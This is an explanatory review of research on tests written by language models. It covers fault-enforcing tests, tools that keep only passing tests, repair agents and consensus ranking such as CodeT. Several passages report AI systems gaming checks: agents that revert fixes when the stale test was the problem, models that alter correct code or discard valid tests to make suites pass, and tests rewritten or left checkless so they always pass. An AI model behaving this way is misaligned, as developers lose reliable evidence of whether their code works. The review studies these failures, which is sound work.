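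The researchers repeated the comparison with programs from three Claude models of increasing size (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8). Every final program was correct with the rules, compared with 62 percent for each model without them, even though the version without rules had the extra repair round. The gap was 38 percentage points for each Claude model, 28 points when GPT-5.3-Codex did all the work and 19 points when Gemini 3.5 Flash did.

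Access to the rules also reduced false alarms. On three tasks with less obvious rules, including the spreadsheet columns, tests written without the rules rejected correct code in 33 percent of checks, while tests written with them never did. Checking general properties on random inputs caught nearly as many faults as tests written with the rules, but 2 of the 15 sets of property checks rejected the reference implementation. Both required a function for reading Roman numerals to reject "IIII". The task's rules forbade only invalid characters, so the model had invented this requirement.

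The benefit disappeared on algorithmic problems. The researchers found no faults in 45 programs for tasks whose difficulty lay in the algorithm, so the tests had no faults to detect. They also tried 24 problems from HumanEval+, a public set of well-specified Python exercises with strict tests. Of 360 programs, 22 were faulty, and the tests caught 13 with the rules and 14 without them.

The 30 faulty programs came from only five tasks, with six programs for each, so the experiment is smaller than it looks. Of the 18 tasks with incomplete requests, the rules led to more correct programs on nine and made no difference on the other nine.

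### Missing information or shared bias

The experiment is better evidence for the value of outside information than for a bias shared by the test writer and the code writers. Sonnet missed 12 faulty programs when it was told only to test edge cases, but the test writer with the rules knew things that the code writer had never been told. For example, the rule that "5-1" is an error both identifies a case to test and supplies the expected result. None of the main comparisons gave the same rules to the code writer, which might then have avoided many of the faults.

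A related objection is that the rules gave away what the hidden suite would check. Haeri and Ghelichi reply that the hidden suite was broader than the rules, and that even with the rules the tests caught only 9 of 12 faulty programs on four further tasks. One of these tasks called for a function that splits a list into chunks and rejects any chunk size below 1. Sonnet tested a size of 0, which the faulty program rejected, and missed that it accepted −1. So having the rules did not guarantee success, but the two test writers still had unequal information.

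The figures for individual code writers don't establish a shared bias either. Without the rules, Sonnet caught 11 of Haiku's 15 faulty programs, 7 of its own 15, and 2 of Opus's 11. It did worst on Opus's programs rather than its own, probably because the stronger models left subtler faults. When the researchers repeated the test-writing step through a different software service, Sonnet caught all 30 of the original faulty programs without any rules, including its own 15, so its misses in the main experiment evidently didn't reflect a fixed inability to detect those faults.

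Most of those misses were omissions. On the eight main tasks, only 3 of the 228 expected results that Sonnet wrote without the rules were wrong. When it included an invalid input, it usually gave the correct expected result, which was that the program should report an error. The rules helped mainly by naming inputs that Sonnet would otherwise have left out.

A model can supply some of that help itself. The researchers asked Sonnet to derive the rules from the request alone and write one test per rule. These tests caught only 47 percent of the faulty programs, because the rules mostly restated the request. When the researchers told Sonnet to concentrate on errors and boundary cases, its tests caught every faulty program but also rejected 33 percent of the correct ones. One rule it invented made Roman numerals case-sensitive, so a test treated "iv" as invalid, although the reference implementation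 accepts it. Better instructions can get a model to consider "5-1", but the person who requested the function must decide whether the answer should be an error or an empty list.

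## Tests written with the faulty code in view

A model that writes tests after writing the program can take the expected results from either the specification or the program itself. Where the two differ, it may follow the program, even if the specification is clear.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from Commons Lang, an open-source Java library. The library's `equals` method should return true whenever two pieces of text contain the same characters. Java can store text in several kinds of object, and a faulty version of the method returned false when it compared "abc" in an ordinary string with "abc" in a StringBuilder, an editable form of text. A model that saw this version chose exactly the right input to expose the fault, this same pair, but wrote a test that expected false. The test passes on the faulty method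 and fails once somebody fixes it. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* calls this kind of test a fault-enforcing test.

### Why models follow the code

A model with the shop's faulty line, `total > 100`, in its context may use that line instead of the shop's rule to work out the price of a $100 order. The code produces a definite result for every input, while a description may leave many cases unspecified.

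Following the code is often reasonable, since most of a typical program is right and the code settles details that nobody wrote down. But it gives the wrong answer on exactly the inputs that could expose a fault. The tendency also appears beyond testing. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that wrong solutions in a model's context lead it to make structurally similar errors across a range of tasks, despite explicit signals that the solutions are wrong.

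Zhao and colleagues measured how faulty code changes the probability that a model assigns to a test. They had three openly available models score existing tests, some fault-enforcing and some that exposed the fault, after reading either the faulty or the fixed code. Models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The score of a test *T* with tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, given code *C*, is the average log probability per token:

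*S*(*T*, *C*) = (1/|*T*|) Σ log *P*(*tᵢ* | *C*, *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁)

Scores closer to zero mean that the model assigns the test a higher probability. With DeepSeek-V3 as the scorer, fault-enforcing tests averaged −1.21 after the faulty code and −1.31 after the fixed code. Tests that exposed the fault showed the opposite pattern, averaging −1.30 after the faulty code and −1.23 after the fixed code. The difference of 0.10 per token for fault-enforcing tests makes a 50-token test about 150 times as likely after the faulty code as after the fixed code. The scores from the other two models shifted in the same directions.

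Models sometimes write tests that contradict the code they are shown. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) made small changes to the behaviour of existing programs and had eight models write tests for the changed versions. About a fifth of the 119,163 tests failed on the changed program, and more than 99 percent of those passed on the original. The paper treats this as a weakness, because the models relied on patterns from their training instead of the new code. If the changes had been faults, however, those tests would have caught them. Models may therefore be best at catching faults in programs that resemble their training data, which is little help to a developer writing something new.

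### The first measurements

In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) asked models to judge expected results rather than write them. Using code from 24 Java repositories, they showed four models a method, a test input and a proposed expected result, and asked whether the result was correct. They then seeded a fault in the method and asked again. When the models could see the whole class, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60 percent of the correct results if the code was right and 47 percent if it was faulty. DeepSeek V3's acceptance rate fell from 55 to 39 percent. In one case a model rejected a correct value because the method was "expected to return -2", a number it had taken from the faulty code.

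These models judged even correct code poorly, and they sometimes rejected a correct test as too vague to be useful. The effect is clearer in GPT-5-mini, a later reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering). It accepted 92 percent of correct results alongside correct code and only 65 percent alongside faulty code.

The models also inferred intended behaviour from names. The test name `shouldThrowForExistingPath`, for example, makes clear that the program should report an error. When the researchers replaced the names of tests and variables with labels such as `test0` and `var0`, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5 to 47.1 percent.

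Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had eleven models write complete tests from five kinds of prompt. The table gives average results on 85 tasks from HumanEval, the original version of HumanEval+. A test counts as correct if it passes on the reference implementation. The last column shows how often the correct tests caught the faulty program from the prompts with incorrect code.

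| Prompt | Correct tests | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Description and correct code | 80.4% | 87.4% |
| Description and incorrect code | 57.1% | 75.0% |
| Correct code only | 64.1% | 64.5% |
| Incorrect code only | 57.2% | 53.3% |

Adding correct code to the description raised the share of correct tests by 2 percentage points, while adding incorrect code lowered it by 21. By this measure alone, showing a model the code would help on average only if the code were correct more than about 91 percent of the time.

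When the code was incorrect, adding the description did not change the share of correct tests, which stayed at 57 percent, but it did help the tests catch more faulty programs. This may be partly because the inputs were better. About half of GPT-4's incorrect tests had bad inputs when it saw only incorrect code, but when it also had the description, 98 percent had wrong expected results instead.

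The researchers looked for the same effect in real software. They began with nearly 1,000 real bugs, but the models produced no correct tests for most, so only 41 remained. Working from code without descriptions, the models detected 13.5 percent of these bugs when they saw the corrected code and 7.1 percent when they saw the faulty code. Those figures count only suites in which every test was correct. When correct tests from other suites are included, the gap narrows to 35.3 versus 31.0 percent. Two of the eleven models also account for most of the gap between 13.5 and 7.1 percent, so this is weak evidence about real projects.

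Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence, from the 318 Java methods with documented bugs also used in their coverage study. They object to one of Huang and colleagues' measures, which counts any test that passes on the faulty program as a sign that the model was misled. In their own data, about 94 percent of such tests also passed on the fixed program, because a faulty program is right on most inputs. They therefore counted only fault-enforcing tests. These made up 3.84 percent of the tests that models wrote from the faulty code, compared with 0.46 percent of those written from the fixed code. Tests that exposed the fault made up 2.98 percent with the faulty code, compared with 8.51 percent with the fixed code.

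### A model's own code and other code

Huang and colleagues found that faulty code misled models less when the models had written it themselves. Models wrote a smaller share of correct tests after seeing incorrect code than after seeing correct code. This gap averaged 17.1 percentage points when the code came from elsewhere and 8.5 when the model had written it.

The researchers don't explain this result, which is an average over models that differed widely. On HumanEval, the share of GPT-4's tests that were correct rose slightly when it saw incorrect code from elsewhere but fell by 16 points when it saw its own incorrect code. The comparison also measures correct tests rather than detected faults, so it doesn't establish that a model is good at catching its own mistakes. It does suggest that incorrect code can mislead a model that didn't write it.

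### Tests before code and after it

In both 2024 studies, the researchers put the code directly into the prompt. A coding agent has usually just written the code itself, earlier in the same conversation. *On the risk of coding before testing*, a 2026 experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, covered both situations.

The researchers took tasks from three public sets: HumanEval+, with 164 exercises; MBPP, with 974 introductory problems; and BigCodeBench, with 1,140 tasks that require software libraries and are closer to ordinary programming work. The five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) each wrote ten programs per task from the description alone. The researchers ran these against the reference tests and discarded programs that were correct, crashed or failed more than half the tests. For each task they then kept the faulty program that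 failed the fewest tests, since its fault was probably the hardest to find.

The models then wrote tests in four situations:

- from the task description alone, in a fresh context;
- from the description and the faulty program;
- from the faulty program alone;
- in a conversation that already contained the faulty program as the model's reply.

The models could repair tests that didn't compile, but they were not told to make the tests pass. Many test-writing tools, by contrast, discard or rewrite any test that fails, which removes the tests that expose faults.

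Tests written from the description alone detected about 25 percent of the faults, and tests written when the faulty code came earlier in the conversation detected about 14 percent, which correspond to the miss rates of 75 and 86 percent used earlier. The table shows how many percentage points each model's detection rate fell compared with the description alone. The last three columns are for prompting methods that the researchers hoped might help.

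| Model | Description and code | Conversation | Summary first | Reasoning first | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 |

Every loss was statistically significant. The first two columns are close for each model, so it made little difference whether the faulty program was in the prompt or in the model's own earlier reply. Adding the description to the code raised fault detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the difference was not significant for any model.

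The researchers repeated the MBPP part of the study with three sets of descriptions they had deliberately made vague. Tests written from these alone detected 11 to 14 percentage points more of the faults than tests written from clear descriptions with the faulty code in view.

### Triggering a fault without detecting it

Konstantinou and colleagues found no sign that seeing the code harmed the tests in other ways, such as by leading the models to write fewer of them or exercise less of the program. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the descriptions and 7,789 when it also saw the code and verified its own work, yet the larger set detected fewer faults. Its tests covered about 97 percent of the code's lines whether it worked from the description or in the conversation.

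It is more revealing to compare triggering a fault, which takes only the right input, with detecting it. Konstantinou and colleagues count a fault as detected only if the test fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference implementation, which is a stricter definition than Hamidi and colleagues used. In the shop's case, any test with an input of 100 triggers the fault. A test that expects 90 detects the fault, and one that expects 100 enforces it. A test that expects 80 fails on both programs, so it counts as detection only under the looser definition.

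Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, even though their inputs often triggered the fewest. Seeing the code apparently helped models find inputs that made the program fail, but the models then more often expected the wrong result for those inputs. A developer who judged the test suites by their inputs alone would therefore sometimes choose the less useful one.

The contrast points to wrong expected results in general, but it doesn't show whether a test expects 100 or 80, and the researchers did not examine the expected results directly. Zhao and colleagues' count of fault-enforcing tests fills this gap, because such tests must agree with the faulty program. They were about eight times as common with the faulty code in view as with the fixed code. So at least part of the loss comes from tests that repeat the fault.

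### Can better prompts help?

Konstantinou and colleagues tried three ways of getting the models to reason more carefully. In the first, the model summarised the code before writing tests. In the second, chain-of-thought prompting, it reasoned about the expected behaviour and the cases worth testing. In the third, it wrote the tests and then answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them. None of these closed the gap, as the table shows, and summarising was about as bad as giving the model only the code.

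Warning a model that the code might be buggy doesn't seem to help much. Konstantinou and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o-mini this warning, and it still based most of its judgements on what the code did.

Zhao and colleagues had more success when they removed the code before the model wrote its tests. The model read the faulty method and described what it was meant to do, then wrote tests from the description without the method's code. In a more demanding version, the model looked for logical mistakes and missing checks before describing how a correct method would behave. The researchers also tried several arrangements that left the code in view. The figures are averages over 13 configurations of the 11 models.

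| What the test writer saw | Fault-enforcing tests | Tests that exposed the fault | Methods whose fault was exposed, of 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 45 |
| Faulty code and a description | 3.80% | 3.17% | 52 |
| Faulty code, with an instruction to look for bugs first | 3.85% | 3.06% | 54 |
| Neither code nor description | 1.62% | 2.52% | 55 |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 73 |
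| Description after a critical review | 1.91% | 4.98% | 87 |

In the fourth row, the method's body was deleted and the model saw only names and the surrounding class, yet its tests exposed faults in more methods than tests written from the faulty code. Many of those tests were guesses, however, and only 57 percent passed on either version of the method, compared with 81 percent when the model had a description. In the third row, the model had the same instruction to look for bugs as in the last row but could see the code, and it did far worse.

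One of the faulty methods built tooltip text for a web page. It should have escaped special characters so that they couldn't disrupt the page, but it inserted them unchanged. According to one model's plain description, the rest of the program was responsible for the escaping, and the resulting suite had three tests that enforced the fault and none that exposed it. After a critical review, the description required the method to do the escaping, and the suite had five tests that exposed the fault and none that enforced it.

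A description derived from faulty code can still carry the fault into the tests. Two people checked all the reviewed descriptions from two of the models. They found that 15 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions preserved the fault and 62 percent described the correct behaviour, compared with 21 and 47 percent for Qwen3-Coder-Plus. The rest did neither. The critical review also led models to invent a few requirements, and the share of tests that failed on both versions of the method rose from about 16 to 18 percent.

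This method is therefore a substitute for a missing specification, and a developer who still has the original request can give the model that instead. Konstantinou and colleagues found a loss and Zhao and colleagues found a gain partly because the former compared their summaries with the original task description, while the latter compared their descriptions with having only the code.

### How far the results apply

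Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately kept the hardest fault for each task, so the detection rates of 14 and 25 percent are not typical. Easier faults would raise both rates and could widen or narrow the gap between them. The tasks were also small, self-contained functions. In a large project, a model may need to read the code to learn how to call it, so hiding all of it may not be practical.

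The conversation was also partly staged, because the researchers inserted a faulty program as the model's reply. A real agent might have run the program and corrected it before writing any tests. The researchers studied only faulty programs, so their results don't show what a developer would lose by withholding correct code. Huang and colleagues found that correct code helps slightly, and one verifier described later did well with correct code in view.

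Most of the five models were cheaper ones, but the evidence so far doesn't suggest that stronger models are harder to mislead. Huang and colleagues found no strong link between a model's coding ability and how easily faulty code misled it. In Zhao and colleagues' study, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, 4.6 percent of the tests that reasoning models wrote from faulty code were fault-enforcing, compared with 2.9 percent for the other models. The models that wrote the most fault-exposing tests when shown the fixed code also tended to write the most fault-enforcing tests when shown the faulty code, perhaps because a model that can work out exactly what a program does is also better at reproducing its mistakes. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

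In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, tests written without the code in view still missed three-quarters of the faults. Those misses can't come from copying the program, so they must come from the causes described earlier, such as untried inputs, hard tasks or a shared misreading.

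## Tests kept only if they pass

Konstantinou and colleagues kept the tests that failed on the faulty program, but many test-writing tools save a test only if it passes on the current code. Otherwise, the tools discard the test or have the model change it.

*CoverUp* (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2024) describes a tool of this kind for Python projects. The tool finds lines of code that the existing tests never run, prompts a model to write tests that run them, and tries each one. It saves a test if it passes and increases coverage. Otherwise, it sends the error message back to the model and requests a better version. A similar tool at Meta, TestGen-LLM, discards failing tests and shows the rest to a developer for approval. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger note that such tools generally assume the code is correct.

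Suppose a tool runs tests on the shop's faulty function, which uses `total > 100`, and keeps only the tests that pass. The model works only from the shop's rule, so it cannot copy the fault, and it writes five correct tests.

| Test | Correct program | Faulty program | Tool's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $50 order costs $50 | Pass | Pass | Saves it |
| A $99 order costs $99 | Pass | Pass | Saves it |
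| A $100 order costs $90 | Pass | Fail | Discards or rewrites it |
| A $100 order costs less than a $99 order | Pass | Fail | Discards or rewrites it |
| A $200 order costs $180 | Pass | Pass | Saves it |

Only the two tests with a $100 order could have revealed the fault, and the tool saves neither. The other three pass and cover every line. If the tool prompts the model to rewrite a failing test, the easiest way to make "$100 costs $90" pass is to change the 90 to 100, which turns a correct test into one that passes only if the code has the fault.

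Every program passes its saved tests, whether it is faulty or correct, so in the earlier formula the miss rate *m* is 1 and the false-alarm rate *a* is 0. The probability that a passing program is wrong is then *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)), which equals *q*, the share of programs that were wrong before testing. This holds however well the model writes tests, because the only informative tests were the ones that failed, and those were discarded.

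*Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) measured the effect on 287 faulty programs by students in an introductory Python course. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that at the time wrote tests without running them, produced 194 suites that failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference implementation, and only 12 that did the reverse. CoverUp generated 400 suites that would have exposed a fault, and CoverAgent, a similar tool, generated 470. Both tools rejected all of these suites. Of the suites they kept, 62 of CoverUp's 91 and 171 of CoverAgent's 287 passed on the faulty program and failed on the reference implementation.

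The comparison with Copilot is rough because a single fault-enforcing test puts a whole suite in that last group, and because the tools used different prompts. The rejected suites are more direct evidence. The researchers also tried a real fault from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. For more than three years, SymPy had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1. Both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

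### Protecting old code and checking new code

The rule makes sense when the code is correct, because a test that fails on correct code must be wrong and can be discarded without loss. The saved tests guard against regressions, which are faults that later changes introduce into working code. If the shop's function has `>=` today, the test "$100 costs $90" passes, and it will fail if somebody later changes the operator to `>`.

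Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) distinguish hardening tests from catching tests in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*. A hardening test passes on the current version of a program and would correctly fail on at least one possible next version. A catching test fails on the current version. They call either kind strong if its result on the current version is correct. A tool that keeps only passing tests can produce hardening tests but never catching ones, so it cannot find a fault in the change a developer has just made. They call this the "Regression Only Trap".

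A test can protect a program against later mistakes but miss a fault that is already there. In one example, a new product should start with an empty list of suppliers, and a test checks this with Python's `not` operator. The test would catch a later change that filled the list by mistake. But `not` gives the same result for a missing list (`None`) as for an empty one, so if the program already creates products with no list at all, the test passes despite the fault.

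Engineers at Meta review each generated test and decide whether its expected result is reasonable, because they can't tell from the code alone whether the test should pass. Harman and colleagues think this may take only seconds. The check depends on an engineer doing the review and knowing what the program should do.

### Faults that generated tests lock in

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* examines 145 pull requests from three Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). A pull request is a proposed change that other developers usually review before merging it into the project. All 145 had already been merged, and the researchers treated the merged code as correct.

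They then created 60,780 mutants of the functions involved. They discarded every mutant that the project's own tests caught, since developers would probably not have merged it. To exclude any that behaved exactly like the original, they gave a model both versions and kept a mutant only if, within eight attempts, the model wrote a test that distinguished them. About 17,500 mutants remained.

For each fault, the researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, but not the correct version. The model wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six rounds to make it pass on the faulty code. An ordinary tool would have discarded any test that still failed, but the researchers kept them. They ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code, which sorted the tests into four classes.

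| Class | Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | Pass | Fail | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | Fail | Pass | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | Pass | Pass | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fail | Fail | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. An ordinary tool keeps only passing tests, so it would have saved the fault-enforcing and weak tests and discarded the fault-revealing ones. Of the saved tests, 21 percent in SciPy, 11 percent in Qiskit and 29 percent in pandas enforced the fault.

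In one SciPy example, the fault inverted a check for a missing setting, so the function raised an error when called normally. The model wrote a test that required the error. Depending on the project, between 37 and 57 percent of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error. A developer reading such a test might well wonder why a normal call should fail.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the pass requirement from the model's tendency to follow code it can see. Haiku may have written a fault-exposing test in the first round and revised it in the second so that it no longer exposed the fault, and only the final version counted. Zhao and colleagues, who included failing tests in their counts, found that fault-enforcing tests were only about 1.3 times as common as fault-exposing ones when models saw faulty code. Their faults, projects and models were different, but their smaller ratio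 suggests that the pass requirement is partly responsible for the larger one here.

The percentages also apply only to pull requests that contain a fault. Mutants are simpler than many real bugs, and the researchers kept only those that a model could detect, so they think the share of fault-revealing tests is, if anything, too high. They tested no model stronger than Haiku.

Reporting every failing test would instead produce many false alarms. Of the tests that still failed after six rounds, only 11 to 14 percent revealed the fault, and the rest were wrong. Mathews and Nagappan found that 63 percent of the suites CoverUp rejected would have exposed the fault, compared with 27 percent for CoverAgent. Harman and colleagues suggest that at least 80 percent of alarms should be real, because engineers abandon tools that waste their time. They recommend running further automatic analysis on a failing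 new test before showing it to anyone.

### Persistence and accumulation

The researchers then followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests and their faults through up to 49 later pull requests in the same project. By the end, 83 to 91 percent of the tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. In nearly all the other cases, developers had rewritten the faulty lines for unrelated reasons. Generated tests began to detect only seven of the faults, all in pandas, after later changes made the faulty code crash.

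This result follows partly from the study's design. A fault and its test keep matching until somebody changes one of them, and the researchers assumed that nobody checked the generated tests. They measured how rarely ordinary development disrupts the match over a typical period of four to nine months. The projects' own tests detected 36 percent of the faults in SciPy at some point, but only 6 percent in Qiskit and 8 percent in pandas.

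Such faults can also accumulate. In a simulation, the researchers went through each project's history, adding faults along with tests that enforced them, until as many as 24 faults were present at once. At the end, 83 to 92 percent of the faults still had a test enforcing them. The projects' own tests caught 30 percent of the faults in SciPy, 14 percent in Qiskit and 21 percent in pandas. Some tests failed only when all the faults were present, so the true shares caught could be as high as 57, 34 and 41 percent. The simulation added about one fault for every two pull requests, and the researchers describe it as a deliberately harsh stress test rather than a model of a normal project.

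### When someone fixes the fault

A customer may later complain about paying full price for a $100 order. The developer changes `>` to `>=`, and the test "$100 costs $100" fails. The failure looks like a regression, so the developer has to work out whether the fix broke something or the test was wrong, which can mean searching the recent history of both the code and the tests. A developer who didn't write the test may assume its expected price was deliberate and undo the fix.

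Repair agents have made similar mistakes with outdated tests. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an agent at Meta that tries to fix whatever made a test fail. Engineers often complained that it reversed the change behind the failure, or otherwise altered the program, when it should have updated the test. The developers added a check for repairs that mostly undid the original change, and an option that let the agent edit tests.

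### Correct code damaged by wrong tests

An incorrect test can lead a model to break a correct program. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had four models solve programming exercises, write ten tests for each from the description, and revise any program that failed any of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first programs were correct on 94.5 percent of the HumanEval exercises, but after one round of revision only 87.2 percent were correct. When the researchers used the benchmark's own tests instead, two rounds of revision raised the figure to 97.6 percent.

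About 89 percent of the model's expected results were right, but only 57 percent of its test suites had no wrong ones. Of every 100 programs, roughly 40 would be correct but still fail a test, while at most five or six would be wrong, so most repair requests were for programs that were already correct.

Repair is more useful on hard problems, where a failing program is more likely to be wrong. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o went from 46 to 48 percent correct after two rounds of repair, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 55.8 to 49.3 percent. The models did less harm when they were told only that a program had failed, not the test or its expected result. With this limited feedback, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about 1 percentage point on HumanEval instead of 7. A model that sees a test's wrong expected result can change the program to produce it.

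Those models date from 2024, and this kind of damage may be less common now. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a newer agent that writes and revises both code and tests. The agent changed correct code to suit a wrong test, or discarded a valid test to suit faulty code, in fewer than 10 percent of its failed cases. In most failures, the program passed the agent's own tests but failed the hidden ones, so the agent had no failing test to prompt a repair.

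### Agents' tests in real repositories

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) found that pull requests involving coding agents were less likely to modify or delete existing tests than those of human developers. If agents regularly rewrote old tests to get their changes through, the reverse should be true. The study covered 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Within the same project, and after adjusting for the size of the change, the odds of modifying an existing test were 24 to 30 percent lower when an agent had taken part, and the odds of deleting one were 23 to 49 percent lower. When pull requests involving agents did modify tests, they were more likely to add checks.

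This is reassuring about tests that people already wrote, but less so about tests the agent wrote itself. If an agent writes a correct test and then rewrites it before submitting, the pull request shows only a new test that passes. The study also left out pull requests that developers rejected, which may have included the worst edits.

Agent logs could show such changes, but a failing test in a log doesn't establish whether the test or the code was wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions, includes a case in which a developer asked for more thorough tests of a function that normalises years. The agent wrote a test that expected 1961, but the function returned 1936. The study records this as the agent's mistake, citing the function's output. That may be correct, but anyone using the same reasoning would also reject a test that had found a real fault.

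Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, an essay on chip design, argues that changing a test changes the specification, so somebody should review the edit separately from the code, even when the old test was faulty. Such a review would miss tests that should have been changed but weren't. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) found that agents were worst at updating tests that still passed but no longer checked the intended behaviour. In one task, a 12-line change to jsoup, a Java library for handling web pages, altered the line breaks in its output. One outdated test removed line breaks before comparing the text, so it still passed, and running the suite gave the agent no reason to look at it.

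*All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) reports that developers complain of "test theater", in which AI-generated tests only confirm that the code does what it already does. Other tests check nothing. A test that calls `price(100)` without checking the result will pass whether the function returns $90 or $100, so a tool that keeps tests when they pass will keep this one. Agents may not be especially prone to leaving checks out, since Milanese and colleagues found that new tests were more likely to include a check when an agent had taken part than when people had worked alone.

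## Ranking programs by agreement with generated tests

Tools that keep only passing tests treat one existing program as correct. Consensus ranking does not assume that any program or test is correct. It has a model write many programs and tests for the same request, runs every program on every test, and picks the program that agrees best with the tests and with the other programs.

Ranking programs is attractive because a model that usually gets a task wrong may still get it right occasionally. In *CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a single program from code-cushman-001, an early OpenAI coding model, was correct for 33.5 percent of the HumanEval exercises. When the model generated 100 programs per exercise, at least one was correct for 77.4 percent. A developer with a trusted test suite could run all 100 and keep one that passed, but a developer without one needs another way to choose.

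### How CodeT works

Chen and colleagues' CodeT method uses the same model to write the programs and the tests. The prompt for the tests contains the exercise's description and the function's name with an empty body, followed by a comment about checking correctness and the opening word of a test. The model then fills in inputs and expected results. The prompt doesn't include the candidate programs, so the model can't copy an expected result from a faulty one. For each HumanEval exercise, the researchers sampled 100 programs and about 400 tests.

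Suppose a model writes ten programs for the shop's discount. Six use `total >= 100`, three use `total > 100`, and one takes off 20 percent instead of 10. The model also writes ten tests. Four check orders of $50, $99, $150 and $200, so they pass under either reading of the rule. Five expect a $100 order to cost $90, and one expects it to cost $100. CodeT normally keeps duplicates, so the five identical tests all count.

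The computer runs all 100 combinations of program and test. CodeT then puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group, called a consensus set, and scores each group:

*score* = (number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass)

| Group | Programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (`>=`) | 6 | 9 | 54 |
| Misread (`>`) | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Stray (20 percent off) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

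CodeT returns any program from the top group, and in this example that program is correct. The test that expects $100 is wrong, but it does little harm because only three programs pass it.

In their experiments, Chen and colleagues took the square root of the number of programs before multiplying it by the number of tests. With the plain product, five programs that pass one test score the same as one program that passes five tests, and the researchers thought the single program was more likely to be correct. The scores in the example become about 22, 9 and 2, so the order stays the same, but the square root can change the order in other cases. One HumanEval exercise asks for a function that removes vowels from a text. Thirty-one correct programs passed 170 tests, while 41 programs that did not handle capital letters passed 147. The plain product ranks the faulty group first, by 6,027 to 5,270,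 whereas the square root puts the correct group first, by about 947 to 941.

### What CodeT assumes

Chen and colleagues assume that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs vary enough that two of them seldom pass the same tests by chance. If both assumptions hold, a large group that passes many tests is probably correct, because wrong programs would mostly fall into small groups.

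But separate samples can share a misreading. If the model tends to read "or more" as "more than", the wrong programs end up in one group instead of many.

### What other rules count

Several other rules use the same runs but count different things. The simplest ranks each program by the number of tests it passes.

Other rules ignore the expected results and compare only what the programs return. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, grouped programs that gave the same outputs on every generated input. In the version that Chen and colleagues built for comparison, the largest group ranks first. MBR-Exec, also from 2022, gives partial credit by counting how many other programs return the same output for each input and adding up the counts. Errors in the expected results therefore can't affect either ranking, but neither rule benefits from the correct ones.

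*GenX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scores programs and tests together, starting every test at 1. A program's score is the share of tests it passes, weighted by the tests' scores. Each test is then rescored as the share of programs that pass it, weighted by the programs' scores, and the process repeats until the scores settle. In the shop's example, the test that expects a $100 order to cost $100 drops to 0.21 after one round, because only the three programs based on the misreading pass it. Failing that test then lowers the correct programs' scores by less, so they rise from 0.90 to 0.97 in the second round.

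The table applies each rule to the ten programs. The rules that compare outputs use the five different inputs in the tests.

| Rule | What it counts | Correct | Misread | Stray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test count | Tests passed | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| AlphaCode-style clustering | Programs with identical outputs | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| MBR-Exec | Matching outputs from other programs | 39 | 36 | 18 |
| CodeT | Programs × tests passed | 54 | 15 | 2 |
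| GenX, second round | Weighted share of tests passed | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

All five choose a correct program because most of the programs are correct, and so are most of the tests that distinguish the two readings. MBR-Exec gives correct and misread programs similar scores because the two kinds differ only on a $100 order.

### CodeT's original results

On HumanEval, Chen and colleagues compared CodeT with rules that counted only the programs in a group or only the tests the group passed. The figures are the percentage of exercises for which the chosen program was correct.

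| Model | One program, no ranking | Programs only | Tests only | CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5 | 41.2 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0 | 44.4 | 35.0 | 50.2 |
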